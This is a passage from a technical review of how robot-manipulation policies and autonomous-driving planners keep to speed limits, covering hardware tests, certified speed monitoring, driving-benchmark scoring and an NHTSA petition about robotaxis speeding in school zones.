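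PACT did better than reinforcement learning from the same starting policy. On four of the tasks, the average share of safe runs was 36% before further training, 42% after training with PPO and 71% after PACT. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost gradient, which provides a more detailed signal than a single noisy score for a whole run. Training the policy to imitate runs recorded with guidance switched on produced 63% safe runs on average, and did better than PACT at stacking blocks, with 59% against 48%.

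### Training alone and with an output correction

The satellite study also compares training the policy to follow a restriction with applying the restriction directly to its output. The spacecraft should keep its arms still as it approaches, because otherwise it may grab the satellite and pull it closer. One version of the policy learned to do this from a reward that depended on distance. In another version, software multiplied the arm commands by a number close to zero while the satellite was far away.

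| Reward depends on distance | Software suppresses arm commands | Success | Total change of velocity from thrusters (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99.5% | 0.045 |
| Yes | No | 97.3% | 0.189 |
| No | Yes | 92.1% | 0.727 |
| No | No | 54.6% | 0.707 |

Either measure alone prevented most failures, but the spacecraft used 16 times as much thrust with only the software restriction as with both. The restriction keeps the arms from moving too early, but it doesn't train the policy to approach efficiently. These figures cover only success and thrust, so they don't show how either measure affects speed violations.

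PACT moves its safety limits into training because its cost functions need the exact positions of objects, which a robot often can't measure in operation. A robot arm measures its own joint speeds, so that reason doesn't apply to joint-speed caps. For these caps, the case for correcting the policy's output during operation depends on what the policy outputs. If it outputs joint velocities, clipping them keeps every command within the cap, and training is useful mainly to help the policy do its task at the permitted speed.

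Clipping the policy's outputs can't guarantee that the lunar robot's body moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second, because the policy outputs joint positions and the body's speed depends on how the feet grip the ground. A safety filter would need a reliable model of that contact. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues suggest adding a certified safety filter in future work, because training with termination probabilities can't provide the same assurance.

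## Tests on physical robots

Most simulations leave out or simplify a robot's own software and motor controller, so hardware tests are needed to show how often an excessive command becomes excessive speed. Bhattacharya and colleagues logged both commanded and actual speeds in a study mainly about avoiding obstacles.

### Resampling a plan that breaks a constraint

In one experiment, π0.5 controlled a Franka arm that had to put an apple on a plate without touching obstacles that were new to the policy. A camera measured the scene once per run, and software fitted a box around each obstacle. The constraints required plans to keep the arm outside the boxes, above the table and within the joints' position ranges, but did not include a speed limit.

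The method, CS-Pi, starts with an ordinary sample $a$ from the policy. The software finds the nearest plan $P(a)$ that satisfies the constraints and measures the distance $\delta$ between the two. If $\delta$ is practically zero, the arm executes the sample unchanged. Otherwise the software mixes the projected plan with fresh noise $\varepsilon$,

$$a_n = n\,P(a) + (1-n)\,\varepsilon, \qquad n=\frac{k}{k+\delta},$$

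and the policy denoises the mixture, starting from time $n$ instead of 0. With $k=5$, the value on the robot, a distance of 0.5 gives $n=0.91$, so the mixture is 91% projected plan and 9% noise. A larger distance adds more noise, which gives the policy more freedom to choose a different route. If the loop reaches its limit of five rounds without a safe sample, the arm executes a projected plan.

The table compares CS-Pi with three alternatives over 20 trials each. A trial is a safe success if the arm completed the task without a collision. The jerk columns describe each trial's highest hand jerk, in metres per second cubed.

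| Method | Safe successes | Median highest jerk | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 2 of 20 | 117 | 210 |
| Guidance | 5 of 20 | 91 | 323 |
| Single projection | 8 of 20 | 167 | 950 |
| CS-Pi | 11 of 20 | 182 | 299 |

CS-Pi leads single projection by three trials, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the unmodified policy is much less likely to be due to chance. The figure of 950 for single projection comes from 17 trials, so it depends on one or two very jerky runs.

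### How the final projection produced excessive commands

CS-Pi's trials contained 1,879 action chunks. The first sample was safe in 73.9% of them, and the loop found a safe sample in another 21.2%. The final projection supplied the remaining 91 chunks (4.8%), which came from 15 of the 20 trials.

Commanded speed exceeded the limit in 0.08% of readings with policy samples and 2.0% with the projection. If all chunks contain about the same number of readings, these rates amount to roughly 100 and 125 excessive commands, so the chunks that used the projection, fewer than one in twenty, produced more than half of the excessive commands.

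The projection can create such commands because it checks the joints' positions but not their speeds. The policy outputs joint velocities, which the software adds up into a path of joint positions. If the projection moves one position by 0.1 radians to clear an obstacle and leaves the previous one in place, the joint has to cover the extra 0.1 radians in one step, a fifteenth of a second, which adds 1.5 radians per second to its speed. Spreading the same shift over ten steps would add 0.15 radians per second.

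The median projection shifted the hand's path by 13.7 millimetres, but 5% of projections shifted it by 170 millimetres or more. In the chunks with these large shifts, the policy's original samples were about as probable under the policy as those in other chunks, which suggests that the projection caused the large shifts, not unusual samples.

Bhattacharya and colleagues propose adding speed and acceleration bounds to the projection. The speed bounds are linear in the joint positions, so they are simple to write, but they may conflict with the obstacle constraint when the arm is already close to a box. After the existing projection had run, the planned path still entered an obstacle by a median of 9.7 millimetres.

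### How a compliant controller hides short excesses

Despite these commands, none of the 130,361 executed joint readings exceeded a speed limit. PolyFlow's simulated hopper had the opposite result, since its motion violated limits even though its plans met all of them.

A compliant controller can keep a joint below its speed limit after a single excessive command, but not after a series of them. Suppose the Franka's compliant controller closes half of the remaining gap to its target in each fifteenth of a second. A target 0.3 radians ahead amounts to a command of 4.5 radians per second, but the joint moves only 0.15 radians, at an average of 2.25 radians per second, which is below the limit of 2.62 for the arm's slowest joints. If the next target is 0.3 radians beyond the first, the gap grows to 0.45 radians and the joint moves at about 3.4 radians per second, which is above that limit.

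The zero also depends on which limits the readings were compared with. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives a limit that falls as a joint approaches the end of its range:

$$\dot q_{\max}(q)=\min\Big(\dot q_{\max},\ \max\big(0,\ -\dot q_{\text{offset}}+\sqrt{2\,\ddot q_{\text{dec}}\,(q_{\max}-q)}\big)\Big).$$

The position-dependent limits keep each joint slow enough to brake before the end of its range, given a safety offset $\dot q_{\text{offset}}$ and a deceleration $\ddot q_{\text{dec}}$ for that joint. The second joint may move at 2.62 radians per second when it is more than 1.6 radians from its upper end, but only at 1.36 when it is half a radian away. The fastest executed reading was 0.77 times its limit. For the second joint, that would be 2.02 radians per second, which would violate the limit half a radian from the end. Bhattacharya and colleagues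 don't state whether they used the fixed limits or the position-dependent ones.

### What the arm does with an excessive command

When a program sends joint positions or velocities to the Franka interface, the commanded speed, acceleration and jerk must all stay within their limits. If any of them doesn't, the robot immediately aborts the motion instead of reducing the command to a permitted speed. Franka's client library has an optional rate limiter, but the control function documented in ROS's *Class Robot* leaves it off by default.

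For a program that computes its own torques, as Moon and colleagues' controller does, Franka Robotics lists only a limit on how quickly the torque may change. The program can therefore set a target that implies any speed, and the arm stops only if the resulting motion triggers another safeguard. The 225 or so excessive commands in the CS-Pi trials probably reached the arm as targets of this kind, because they would have aborted the motion if sent as direct joint-speed commands.

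An abort protects the arm but also ends the run. A policy that often commands too much speed may therefore never actually exceed the limit, yet finish few tasks, so a hardware study should count aborts as well as violations.

### Certified speed monitoring

The interface's checks apply to commands, but industrial robots also have safety functions that stop the machine if its measured speed exceeds a configured limit. These functions work the same way whether the command came from a neural network, a conventional planner or a person with a joystick.

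The third edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers industrial robots and has clauses on speed-limit monitoring and protective stops. It also has a binding annex that, according to IDEC, sets performance requirements for safety functions. It divides robots into two classes by mass, force and maximum speed. The control-systems company KEBA explains in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* that the speed of Class II robots must be safely monitored in manual reduced-speed mode, which is used for teaching the robot. ISO 10218-1 does not apply to non-industrial robots such as surgical or consumer machines, but ANSI, the American standards body, notes that its safety principles can be used for them.

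Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) lists separate functions for limiting joint speed and hand speed. Both are rated at performance level d, category 3, which means that a single fault must not disable them. The datasheet gives a probability of dangerous failure below $10^{-7}$ per hour, or less than one failure in about 1,100 years of continuous operation. This figure covers failures of the monitoring and does not measure how often a policy exceeds the speed limits. It comes from an analysis of the components and their redundancy, because confirming it by testing would take about 30 million hours without a failure.

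In July 2026, the arm was still being certified against the 2011 edition of the standard. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* gives spring 2027 as the expected withdrawal date for that edition. With system software older than version 5.10, a laboratory also had to leave the hand-speed limit unconfigured to run its policy through the research interface. The datasheet lists no such restriction for the joint-speed limit.

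Even a working monitor allows a brief violation, because it reacts only after the speed has passed the limit. Suppose a hand moving at a limit of 0.25 metres per second accelerates at 9 metres per second squared, the most the Franka interface accepts. If the monitor takes 10 milliseconds to respond, the hand reaches 0.34 metres per second before braking starts. Engineers can allow for this by setting the monitored limit below the dangerous speed.

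### Running policies faster than their demonstrations

A policy that imitates slow demonstrations is unlikely to exceed a speed limit until someone speeds it up. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) sped up flow-matching policies on one seven-jointed arm of a Rokae humanoid robot. The policies output small displacements of the hand, and the robot carries out 30 per second.

The simplest way to double the pace is to merge each pair of displacements into one. FreeSpeed instead keeps about half of the displacements and lengthens them by a factor that depends on how straight the planned movement is. For a requested doubling,

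$$f = 1+0.8\,e^{-50(1-\cos\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ is the sharpest turn between successive displacements in the chunk. The hand moves at 1.8 times its original speed along a straight line, at 1.37 times if the plan contains a 10-degree turn, and at nearly its original speed if it contains a 20-degree turn. Turns and hesitant movements are most common near grasping and placing, so the method speeds up mainly the motion in between.

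The next table shows average success on four tasks, with 20 runs per task at each pace. The last column is calculated from the number of steps that successful runs took.

| Requested pace | Success, simple method | Success, FreeSpeed | Actual pace, FreeSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2× | 55.0% | 90.0% | 0.40× |
| 0.5× | 82.5% | 96.2% | 0.68× |
| 2× | 77.5% | 97.5% | 1.44× |
| 3× | 38.8% | 95.0% | 1.62× |
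| 4× | 11.2% | 91.2% | 1.75× |

The unmodified policies succeeded in 93.8% of runs, so FreeSpeed's apparent improvement at a requested doubling of speed is only three runs out of 80. The simple method's losses are far too large to be due to chance. Hu and colleagues attribute them to unfamiliar observations, since longer steps take the robot through states further from its training data.

Success also fell when the simple method slowed the robot down, so scaling a policy's output to meet a lower speed cap may reduce success. FreeSpeed avoids most of this drop in success, partly by slowing down less than requested. At a requested half pace, its displacements are longer than half their original length whenever the plan isn't straight, so the requested pace does not work as a speed cap.

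The robot's software limited each displacement to 35 millimetres and 60 milliradians, which at 30 commands per second corresponds to 1.05 metres and 1.8 radians per second. No command exceeded these limits at any pace. However, this was an easy test for speed. One comparison method multiplied every retained displacement by four, so the policies' original displacements in those runs must have been shorter than 9 millimetres, a hand speed of about 0.26 metres per second. Hu and colleagues report neither joint speeds nor executed speeds. The limit on hand displacement also doesn't bound joint speeds, because an almost fully extended arm may need fast joint movements to move the hand a small distance.

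In simulations by Hu and colleagues, 59.7% of actions at a fixed doubling of pace exceeded the controller's original limit on displacement and rotation per step. They raised that limit fourfold whenever they changed the pace, so the simulated success rates at those paces apply to a robot with looser limits.

### Learning to move within a tighter limit

Xu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffOG*, imposed speed limits on a diffusion policy that controlled ALOHA arms, a low-cost design for research on two-armed manipulation. The policy returns joint angles, and an optimisation layer adjusts them before execution. In its simplest form, the layer solves

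$$\min_y\ \tfrac12\|y-a\|^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\dot y\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |y_{t+1}-y_t|\le d_{\max}\,\Delta t,$$

where $a$ is the policy's plan, $y$ the adjusted plan, $\dot y$ its joint speeds and $\alpha$ the weight on smoothness. The constraint is a hard cap on each joint's commanded speed, and a further constraint applies the same cap between one chunk and the next. DiffOG replaces the plain distance $\|y-a\|^2$ with a cost that a transformer computes from the plan. Training on the demonstrations teaches the transformer which changes keep the result close to what the demonstrators did.

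The caps on joint speed ranged from 0.12 to 0.59 radians per second in a task where two arms stack a bowl and two cups, and from 0.23 to 0.41 in a task where one arm carries a glass with a spoon balanced on top. Xu and colleagues based the caps on the range of joint angles in the demonstrations, not on motor limits or the safety of people nearby. Under the same caps, they compared DiffOG with clipping each step and with an iterative penalty method.

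| Task | No correction | Clipping | Penalty method | DiffOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowl and cups | 9 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Carry glass and spoon | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

In the stacking task, clipping typically failed because the arm could not grasp the bowl. Clipping slows the joints but not the gripper, so the gripper may have closed too early. In the other task, every correction did better than no correction because jerky motion makes the spoon fall. A speed cap can help or harm the same type of policy, depending on the task.

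With 15 runs per method, only the largest differences are informative. If DiffOG and clipping were equally good at stacking, a gap as large as nine successes to two would occur about 2% of the time. DiffOG's lead of ten to seven over the penalty method in the spoon task could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues report maximum joint speeds but no violation counts. They calculate the speeds from the actions, so the figures don't measure how fast the arms moved. They also average the maxima over all joints, and that average can be well below the cap even if one joint exceeds it. For DiffOG and clipping, the commands should stay within the caps by construction, apart from small numerical errors. The penalty method stops adjusting when the remaining violation is below 0.01 radians, a third of the tightest cap on a single step.

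### Rare violations and short tests

Of these three studies, only the CS-Pi study compares executed speeds with a limit. Its 130,361 readings come from seven joints at 18,623 time steps, which is only about 21 minutes of motion at 15 steps per second. By the $3/n$ rule, a count of zero in 21 minutes is compatible with almost nine violations per hour, even if violations occur independently, so a robot that works all day could have dozens. Showing that a policy speeds less than once in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a violation.

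Simulation can supply that many hours, but it covers only the controller, load and camera errors that its designers include. A short hardware test can reveal a frequent fault, such as the lag that made the Franka arm touch obstacles, and measure it for use in a simulator. It is much less likely to reveal a rare fault, especially when every trial uses the same task and one of two layouts.

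## Driving benchmarks and records of cars on the road

Cars provide far more data on speeding than robot arms do, because road limits are public and researchers have recorded more than a thousand hours of driving for testing planners. But among the driving benchmarks nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, only nuPlan counts speeding in its score. Public records of driverless cars contain individual complaints but no rates of speeding.

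### nuPlan's speed-limit score

nuPlan combines a simulator with about 1,300 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, drives a simulated car through a recorded traffic scene for up to 15 seconds. The other road users either replay their recorded movements or react to the car.

The documentation of nuPlan (2023) defines the speed-limit score as

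$$S=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\int_0^T \max(0,\ v(t)-c(t))\,dt}{2.23\,T}\right),$$

where $v$ is the simulated car's speed, $c$ the limit in its current lane and $T$ the length of the scenario in seconds. The constant 2.23 metres per second is 5 mph. The integral multiplies each excess by its duration, so a short, severe violation can score the same as a long, trivial one.

The total score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), so the speed limit accounts for at most a quarter of the total. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) lists the same weights. Other factors multiply this average and can reduce it to zero, for instance after a collision that the planner caused.

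| Speeding in a 15-second scenario | Speed score | Points lost out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph over for 1.5 seconds | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 20 mph over for 1 second | 0.73 | 6.7 |
| 1.33 mph over throughout | 0.73 | 6.7 |
| Braking from 40 to 20 mph only after the sign | 0.40 | 15 |
| 5 mph over throughout | 0 | 25 |
| 25 mph over throughout | 0 | 25 |

A car that leaves the road by more than 0.3 metres scores zero overall, but one that drives down an empty street at 25 mph over the limit can still get 75 points. The last two rows also get the same speed-limit score, because that score reaches zero at an average excess of 5 mph.

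Averaging over scenarios further reduces a violation's effect on the score. On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 scenarios, braking after the sign in one scenario lowers the average speed score by about 0.05 points out of 100. nuPlan's software also records the number of violations and the largest excess over the limit, which would reveal such a case, but most planner papers publish only the score.

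The score is lenient at junctions. On a lane connector, which joins two lanes across a junction, it applies the higher of the two lanes' limits. A car crossing from a 40 mph road into a 20 mph street may therefore drive at 40 mph until it leaves the junction.

### Why PDM could leave speed out of its own scoring

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner, and an early version of it was part of the system that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It generates 15 candidate plans by combining three positions in the lane with five target speeds, set at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the limit. It then simulates each plan for four seconds and picks the one with the best score. This internal score closely follows nuPlan's but has no speed-limit term. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Predictive Driver Model* that the proposals already comply with the current limit by construction.

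The candidates get their speeds from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following traffic:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $v_0$ is the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap. PDM sets $a$ to 1.5 metres per second squared and $\delta$ to 10. On an empty road, a car 10% below its target accelerates at about 1 metre per second squared, and one 10% above it brakes at 2.4. At the target, the acceleration is zero, and a vehicle ahead can only reduce it. Since no target is above the limit, a car that starts within the limit won't accelerate past it.

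This argument covers only the current limit. The formula has no term for a lower limit further along the road, so a car can still be going too fast when it reaches one. The argument also depends on the map. Where the map has no limit, PDM uses 15 metres per second (34 mph), which would be well over the limit on a 25 mph street.

PDM-Hybrid, the version with a learned component added, follows the rule-based plan for the first two seconds and a neural network's forecast after that. The forecast has no such bound, but the simulated car replans before reaching that part of the plan. In *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner and colleagues report a speed score of 100, after rounding, for PDM-Hybrid and 97 for a replay of the human drivers.

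The human drivers' speeding also affects the progress score, which compares the planner's progress with theirs. PDM-Hybrid scored only 90 to 92 for progress, and Dauner and colleagues note that a perfect score is practically impossible because the human drivers often exceed the limit. Even so, nuPlan's weights don't reward speeding. A planner that drives at 31 mph throughout a scenario with a 30 mph limit loses 5 points for speeding and gains at most about 1 for progress.

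### Rule-based, imitation, diffusion and reinforcement-learned planners

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most closely matched comparison. The researchers converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 scenarios and tested five nuPlan planners on them. The table gives the results with replayed traffic.

| Planner | Type | Speed score | Progress | Total |
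|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | – | 99.97 | 99.13 | 90.71 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 99.99 | 50.21 | 48.07 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 99.98 | 36.22 | 34.00 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, with rule-based corrections | 99.99 | 39.14 | 36.74 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation, by diffusion | 99.97 | 48.65 | 37.49 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 99.98 | 83.29 | 72.57 |

The speed scores are too close together to rank the planners. If each scenario lasts 15 seconds, a score of 99.97 corresponds to a total excess of about 12 metres over all 1,182 scenarios, which a single car could produce by driving 20 mph over the limit for 1.3 seconds. The planners also had little opportunity to speed, since many of the streets were crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. Four of the five planners covered about half the human drivers' distance or less.

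Canevaro and colleagues also added random noise to the planners' acceleration and steering commands. This test could reveal planners that leave too little margin below the speed limit, but the paper reports only total scores for it.

The training method made a clearer difference in *Plan-R1*, by Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), who found speeding in over 10% of nuPlan's training scenes. They trained a transformer to imitate the recorded driving, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with rewards for safety, comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit. The next table shows nuPlan scores for versions of this planner.

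| Training | Speed score | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.57 | 91.64 | 85.61 |
| With reinforcement learning, all rewards | 99.45 | 91.94 | 91.23 |
| Same, without the speed reward | 92.29 | 98.02 | 90.04 |
| Same, without the progress reward | 99.69 | 68.95 | 80.01 |

Imitation alone produced a speed score close to the 97 that Dauner and colleagues measured for human drivers on a different set of scenarios. A score of 96.57 could mean that every car drove 0.17 mph too fast or that one in 29 drove at least 5 mph too fast throughout. Tang and colleagues also show one scene in which the human driver speeds. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner copied the violation and the reinforcement-learned planner did not, but one scene is not enough to estimate how often each planner speeds.

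Reinforcement learning reduced speeding only when the reward included a speed-limit term. Without that term, the planner sped more than it had after imitation alone, but its total score was only 1.2 points below that of the full version. Under nuPlan's weights, the lower speed score lowered the total by about 1.8 points and the extra progress raised it by 1.9, so comparing only the totals would miss most of the increase in speeding. The difference in totals came from other terms, including more collisions.

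*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on Val14 that reinforcement learning improved this planner's speed-limit compliance. Maximum longitudinal jerk also rose, but nuPlan's comfort score barely changed.

In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) found larger differences between planners. The team, from the self-driving car company Motional, tested seven planners on 7,051 nuPlan scenarios from Las Vegas and scored violations from 0 (none) to 1 (significant). They then ran four of the planners with the car's complete software in 717 simulations of 30 seconds each.

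| Planner | How it chooses a plan | Violation measure | Seconds above the limit, full software |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Traffic-following formula | 0.09 | – |
| DriveIRL | Learned choice from fixed candidates | 0.12 | 4.39 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | Same, with a collision filter | 0.12 | 2.07 |
| PBP | Imitation | 0.18 | – |
| TreeIRL | Tree search, then learned choice | 0.20 | 5.01 |
| MCTS | Tree search | 0.28 | 3.81 |
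| Gigaflow | Reinforcement learning | 0.29 | – |

The rule-based planner sped least and the reinforcement-learned one most, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes speeding. Motional wrote its own version of Gigaflow because the original code was not available. CaRL, also trained by reinforcement learning, almost never sped in Canevaro and colleagues' tests. The measures may also not be comparable. IDM scored 0.09 although its formula doesn't accelerate a car past the limit, possibly because some simulations started with the car already above the limit, at the human driver's speed.

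The tree search's scoring rule probably contributed to the high figure for MCTS. It treats the limit as a target, with a penalty proportional to $|v_{\max}-v|$ and a bonus for any speed within 0.5 metres per second of the limit. Driving 0.4 metres per second above the limit therefore scores as well as driving 0.4 metres per second below it.

TreeIRL sped less than MCTS by the first measure but spent more time above the limit in the second test, which ran the planners with the car's complete software and used different scenes. Speeding also depended on the program that turns plans into feasible motion. In a separate set of 605 simulations, DriveIRL spent 4.14 seconds above the limit with one such program and 5.76 seconds with another.

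### Benchmarks that don't score speeding

NAVSIM scores a four-second plan by simulating how a car would follow it while the other road users replay their recorded movements. Zhu and colleagues give the formula for its original score, named PDMS after the Predictive Driver Model:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC penalises collisions, and DAC penalises leaving the road. EP measures progress, TTC measures time to collision, and C measures comfort. The formula has no speed-limit term. Zhu and colleagues list additions in NAVSIM's second version for driving direction, lane keeping and comfort, but none for speed limits.

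NAVSIM uses the same weights as PDM's internal score, so its lack of a speed-limit penalty probably comes from PDM too. PDM didn't need the penalty because every candidate plan it scored already complied with the limit. NAVSIM applies the same kind of score to neural networks, whose plans aren't restricted to the limit. Progress makes up five twelfths of the weighted average, so a network trained to maximise the score may gain by driving faster and loses nothing directly for exceeding the limit.

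The original score also gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this omission by comparing 42 pairs of plans that differed in whether the car drove on the wrong side. The wrong-way cars travelled 8.8 metres against traffic on average, yet the mean scores differed by only 0.00002. Training on the score made direction compliance worse in two versions of one planner but improved it in another. Such training could affect speeding in the same way, but they did not measure it.

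Bench2Drive, which runs in the driving simulator CARLA, doesn't penalise speeding either. Its driving score penalises collisions, running red lights and ignoring stop signs, among other things. A separate efficiency measure detects cars that are too slow by comparing their speed with that of nearby traffic.

### The petition about Tesla Robotaxis

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, received a petition on 23 September 2026 and opened a review of it, DP26010, on 9 October (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The petitioner alleges that Tesla Robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones while their automated driving system is engaged. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles of the 2026 model year.

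NHTSA counts four reports, one made to the agency and three from social media, and lists no crashes, injuries or deaths. The report to the agency may be the petition itself, which has its own complaint number. If so, the evidence consists of the three videos the petitioner supplied.

NHTSA is reviewing an allegation that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones and has not found that they do. It opened the petition to decide whether to grant a request for an investigation. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), a Bloomberg report published on 13 October, states that the agency had not yet decided and that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It also mentions federal investigations of Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, but those concern cars that failed to slow or stop fully for school buses.

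### Four causes of speeding on the road

A car may speed because its software has the wrong limit. School zones make this more likely, since their lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights flash. A map that stores one limit per lane can't represent these changes. A Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised driving system often misreads speed limits, Claims Journal reported in September 2026. The supervised system requires a driver's attention, so the finding doesn't establish the cause of any Robotaxi's speed.

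nuPlan can't detect this fault. Its scoring software takes the limit from the same map that planners such as PDM use, so a planner that obeys a wrong limit gets a perfect speed score.

*Late braking* occurs when the software has the right limit but starts slowing the car too late, as in the earlier example of a car that needs 60 metres to slow from 40 to 20 mph.

The third cause is *imitation of human drivers*. A network that receives the correct limit as an input can still drive at the speed people choose on such roads. Tang and colleagues' planner had this problem in simulation until they added the speed reward.

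A company may deliberately allow a car to exceed the limit, for example to keep pace with traffic. Tesla's supervised system has let drivers set a speed above the posted limit. Tesla recalled the software in February 2023. According to the recall notice, the software might not adequately account for these adjustments and might respond insufficiently to changes in posted limits.

Suppose a car drives at 30 mph in an active 20 mph school zone. The table shows what its internal records would contain in each case.

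| Cause | Limit in the software | Speed the planner aims for | Actual speed in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit | 30 | 30 | Stays at 30 |
| Late braking | 20 | 20 | Falls from 30 to 20 |
| Imitation | 20 | 30, learned from drivers | Stays near 30 |
| Deliberate allowance | 20 | 30, set by a rule or a person | Stays at 30 |

Late braking is the only one of the four causes that looks distinct on video. Telling the other three apart requires the speed limit stored in the software, the planner's target speed and the car's settings, and NHTSA's summary of the petition includes none of these. Even with those records, imitation of human drivers can be hard to distinguish from a deliberate allowance for speeding if the company chose its training data knowing that the drivers sped.

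### Why there is no rate per mile

Calculating a violation rate requires a count of violations and the distance over which they occurred, and the petition provides neither. Its reports cover only incidents that someone noticed and posted, and NHTSA's summary doesn't give the distance the cars drove through active school zones.

Suppose each of the 1,000 cars passes through one active school zone on each of 20 school days, for a total of 20,000 passes. The cars sped on 0.015% of passes if the three videos show every violation, and on 15% if bystanders filmed only one violation in a thousand. The absence of crashes doesn't narrow this range much, because most speeding doesn't end in a crash.

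Companies could use their own logs to calculate how often their cars exceed the speed limit, but published road tests may leave this out. Tomov and colleagues drove 536 miles on public roads around Las Vegas with their four planners, and the cars recorded their own motion. The paper reports safety takeovers, harsh braking and slow driving for these drives, but it reports time above the speed limit only for its simulations.
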